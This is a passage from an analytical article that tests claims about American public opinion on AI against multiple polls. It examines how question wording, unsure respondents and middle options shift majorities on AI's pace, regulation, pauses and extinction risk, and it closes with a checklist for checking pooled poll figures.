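| Over 10% unsure, since February | 63.4 | 63.5 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
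| Over 10% unsure, since May | 64.0 | 64.0 | 72.3 | 72.3 |

Two rows contain only one pollster each, so weighting makes no difference there and the grid has 20 distinct specifications. Their estimates range from 63% to 74%. When unsure respondents are kept, all the other choices together move the estimate by only about 2 points, but dropping those respondents can raise it by more than 10. Averaging on the bell-curve scale instead would change no result by more than about 0.2 points. Using Pew alone gives 63% with unsure respondents kept and 75% with them dropped.

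The majority would be false only if all these polls overstated the "too fast" answer by at least 13 points. In Pew's comparison with official statistics, the largest error shared by the probability panels was 8 or 9 points, on voter turnout. An error of that size would still leave a majority.

The close match between Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% is partly luck, though. Pew's respondents could choose "not sure" and 16% did, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Of YouGov's two May polls, the one that offered the option had a "too fast" share 6 points lower and an unsure share 12 points higher, which suggests that about half of the unsure would otherwise have said "too fast". Adding half of Pew's unsure to its 63% gives 71%, the same as YouGov's figure without the option and 7 points above AP-NORC's. The wording, the panel or the date could explain the 7-point difference.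 AP-NORC's "too slow" share was also four times Pew's, so the two questions may not work in quite the same way.

The same claim would have failed the test in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of respondents that year thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. Excluding the uncertain respondents raises the 49% to 60%, so whether "most Americans" thought AI was moving too fast depended on whether those respondents were counted.

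### From "too fast" to "slow it down"

People who think AI is moving too fast don't necessarily agree on what to do about it. Polls on what to do give very different results depending on the question format.

| Poll | Choice | Slower or more careful | Faster | Neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Speed up or slow down, with an argument for each side and a neutral position | 47% | 24% | 29% |
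| Axios Harris, 2025 | Companies should get AI right even if that is slower, or advance rapidly | 77% | 23% | none shown |
| Gallup | Government should keep safety rules even if that is slower, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) is the only one of the three without a majority, partly because it offered a neutral position. Even if all 29% in the middle had chosen to slow down, the total would be 76%, just short of the Axios Harris result in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The Axios Harris question also linked speed to the risk of mistakes, which few people will choose. Opinion may also have shifted between the two polls. Gallup, which worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness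 in technology, asked about existing rules, which people may be reluctant to give up.

A September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those polled, 47% wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Twelve days earlier, CBS News had announced that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results fit that description, but neither option has a majority on its own. Together they reach 77%, which includes the 30% who want much more than a slowdown.

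When the Future of Life Institute asked separately about an immediate pause until safety is proven, just under two-thirds of adults backed it, whereas 30% chose a similar proposal from Quinnipiac's list. For the two results to agree, about three-quarters of Quinnipiac's "slow down" group would have to accept a pause when offered no milder alternative. That is plausible, because a pause is also a way of slowing down. The institute has a stake in the answer and polled a year earlier, so the question format may not explain the whole gap. "Most Americans want a pause" is true only in the sense that most would accept one, and the evidence doesn't show that most prefer it to a slowdown.

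Some questions on pace can't be pooled, even though they look as if they can. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 51% said AI was moving faster than they had expected, and 38% said about as fast. A person can be surprised by the speed and still be delighted by it, so this result doesn't belong in the grid.

### Has government done enough?

In 2026, two university pollsters asked general questions about AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether government has done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI, and Quinnipiac University asked whether government "is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not".

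| Poll (2026) | Not enough | Enough or too much | No opinion | Not enough, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, February–March | 65% | 34% | 1% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac, March | 74% | 13% | 13% | 85% |
| Annenberg, June–July | 68% | 30% | 1% | 69% |

The majority holds in every column, with at least 65% saying government has not done enough. But dropping people without an opinion widens the gap between the two spring polls from 9 points to 19. Annenberg's "about the right amount" probably attracted people who had no view and wanted a safe answer. If all 13% without an opinion in Quinnipiac's poll had chosen it, the "enough" side would have reached 26%, much closer to Annenberg's 34%.

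Questions that ask people to accept a tradeoff produce even larger majorities. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The largest measured effect of the tendency to agree is about 15 points, and subtracting it from the 77-point lead would still leave 62. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reports that 80% of registered voters in a Fox poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, while 19% put innovation first. The average of Gallup's 80%, Quinnipiac's 86% and Fox's 80% is 82%, but that figure doesn't correspond to any question the polls asked. The three results support the looser claim that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety rules.

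The Fox poll made voters pick one goal, so the 19% who chose innovation do not include everyone who values it. In the AP-NORC poll, where respondents rated each goal separately and could rate them all highly, about half of adults called promoting technological innovation an extremely or very important goal for the government.

When Fox also asked how urgent it is for the federal government to address AI regulation, 40% said extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent. These answers can't be pooled with answers that there is "too little" regulation, because someone who wants Washington to override strict state laws could also think the matter urgent.

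#### Differences between groups

A majority can hold across polls even when claims about who belongs to it do not. In the Fox poll, voters aged 65 and over were 15 points more likely than those under 30 to call regulation urgent (84% to 69%). In Annenberg's summer survey, younger adults were 4 points more likely than the oldest group to say that government has done too little (74% to 70%). The margin of error on Annenberg's difference is about 10 points, so its data are consistent with no age gap but not with a 15-point gap in the other direction. The two surveys used different questions and sampled different populations, and only the Fox poll supports the claim that older Americans want AI regulated more.

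The partisan gap on pace also varies between polls. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, the gap was 5 points (71% to 66%). In the autumn, President Trump argued publicly against slowing down, which may have changed Republicans' views, but the two polls also used different panels. Democrats were more worried in both polls, but one poll alone is not enough to establish the size of the gap.

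### Extinction without a prompt

All the questions so far mention AI, which points respondents to that worry. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, instead asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It recruits about 300 Americans for each survey through Prolific and counts everyone who names AI, robots or computers. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the survey after that. The group's newest figure is 34%.

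The group calls the method rough, and some of the answers contradict one another. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of about 5 points at 34%, so chance can't explain the rise from 7%. But Prolific users may not resemble the public. Open answers also require recoding decisions. For example, the observatory doesn't count "technology" as a mention of AI, although some people who wrote it probably meant AI.

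Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, compared an open question with a list. In their survey of 1,452 British adults, weighted to match the population, 9% named AI without a prompt. In a 2023 YouGov poll, about 17% of Britons picked AI or robots from a list of possible causes. The difference is larger than it looks, because Elsey and Moss's respondents mostly gave three answers and YouGov's seem to have picked about two. AI therefore made up roughly 3% of the answers to the open question and 8% or 9% of those from the list. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may worry about looking silly. For climate change, the open question gave the higher figure, with 58% naming it unprompted and 38% choosing it from the list.

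An open question measures what comes to mind first, and a closed question measures how people react to an idea once they have heard it. Neither format is the correct one, but a headline is misleading if it presents one measure as the other.

Ranking exercises measure something different, the relative appeal of the options. In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) explain the technique, maximum difference scaling, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18 (three on each of six themes), and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk lowest.

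This method makes respondents choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it gives only relative scores. If everybody were terrified of extinction and slightly more terrified of losing their job, extinction would still score lower. The results also depend on how well each message is written. One about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

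A large share of people can believe in a danger and still give it little priority. In the June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but Jain reports that only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

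A published majority can also fail when it suggests that people are not worried about extinction. YouGov asked whether people agreed with a claim, adapted from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that building an artificial superintelligence would kill the whole human race. Of those asked, 22% agreed, 50% disagreed and 28% were unsure. YouGov wrote that "most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat", but 50% is not a majority, although excluding the unsure would raise it to 69%. More importantly, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% could see AI as an existential threat and should still disagree with a statement that everyone will certainly die.

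### Sorting the claims

The table sorts common claims about American opinion by how they fare in these tests. The percentages are the lowest and highest results under the alternatives considered, and some come from different questions.

| Claim | Results | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **The direction holds under all choices** | | |
| AI is advancing too fast (2026) | 63–75% | Three pollsters agree, and the lowest estimate is far above half |
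| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65–85% | Holds with and without an "about right" option |
| Safety rules are worth slower development | 80–86% | Holds whether pollsters offer one proposal or two sides |
| More Americans are negative than positive about AI overall | Leads of 15–43 points | Holds in 2026 probability polls that offer two opposing sides |
| **The majority depends on the choices** | | |
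| Most Americans are negative about AI overall | 39–57% | Depends on the middle option |
| Most Americans want AI development paused until it is safe | 30% to nearly two-thirds | Depends on whether "slow down" is also on offer |
| Most Americans reject the idea that superintelligence would kill everyone | 50–69% | Depends on the 28% who were unsure |
| **No poolable answer** | | |
| Americans support blocking state AI laws | 19–71% | The questions propose different actions and alternatives |
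| Americans believe AI threatens human survival | 22–73% | The questions measure certainty, likelihood or concern |
| Older Americans want AI regulated more than younger ones do | 15 points more to 4 points less | Only two polls, which ask about different things |

The claim about pace moved from the second group to the first between 2023 and 2026, and one well-designed split-ballot experiment could also move the claim about a pause to the first group.

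Claims in the first group hold only for the formats that pollsters have tried. For instance, nobody has yet asked a random half of a sample whether AI is moving "too fast" after describing how a slowdown might set back medical research, and the 63% might not hold up in that format.

### A checklist for a published pooled figure

1. Find the question whose answer the figure estimates. If the write-up says only "concern about AI", the average may mix feelings, predictions and policy preferences.
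2. Work out who is in the denominator. This catches majorities that appear only after the analyst drops people who were unsure or had never heard of AI.
3. See where the middle answers went. An analyst who divides them in proportion to the two sides can turn Gallup's 39% into 81%.
4. Separate the strong answers from the mild ones. Otherwise "somewhat concerned" can supply half of an alarming total.
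5. Count pollsters as well as polls. This catches averages that one busy panel dominates.
6. Check whether any two pollsters asked the same question. If none did, the analyst can't have separated house effects from wording effects, whatever the model reports.
7. Read the full question and whatever came before it. This catches arguments, slogans and missing alternatives, which toplines hide.
8. Compare the wording and the answer options across dates. A new set of options can look like a sudden change of mind, as it did with YouGov's figures on optimism in March 2026.
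9. Compare the margin of error with the spread of the polls. A margin of 1 point around results that differ by 16 covers only sampling error.
10. Ask for the lowest and highest estimates, not just the preferred one. This catches an analyst who tried several specifications and published the most striking.
11. Look for an open-ended or ranking question on the same subject. This catches the mistake of treating agreement with a pollster's prompt as something people already had on their minds.
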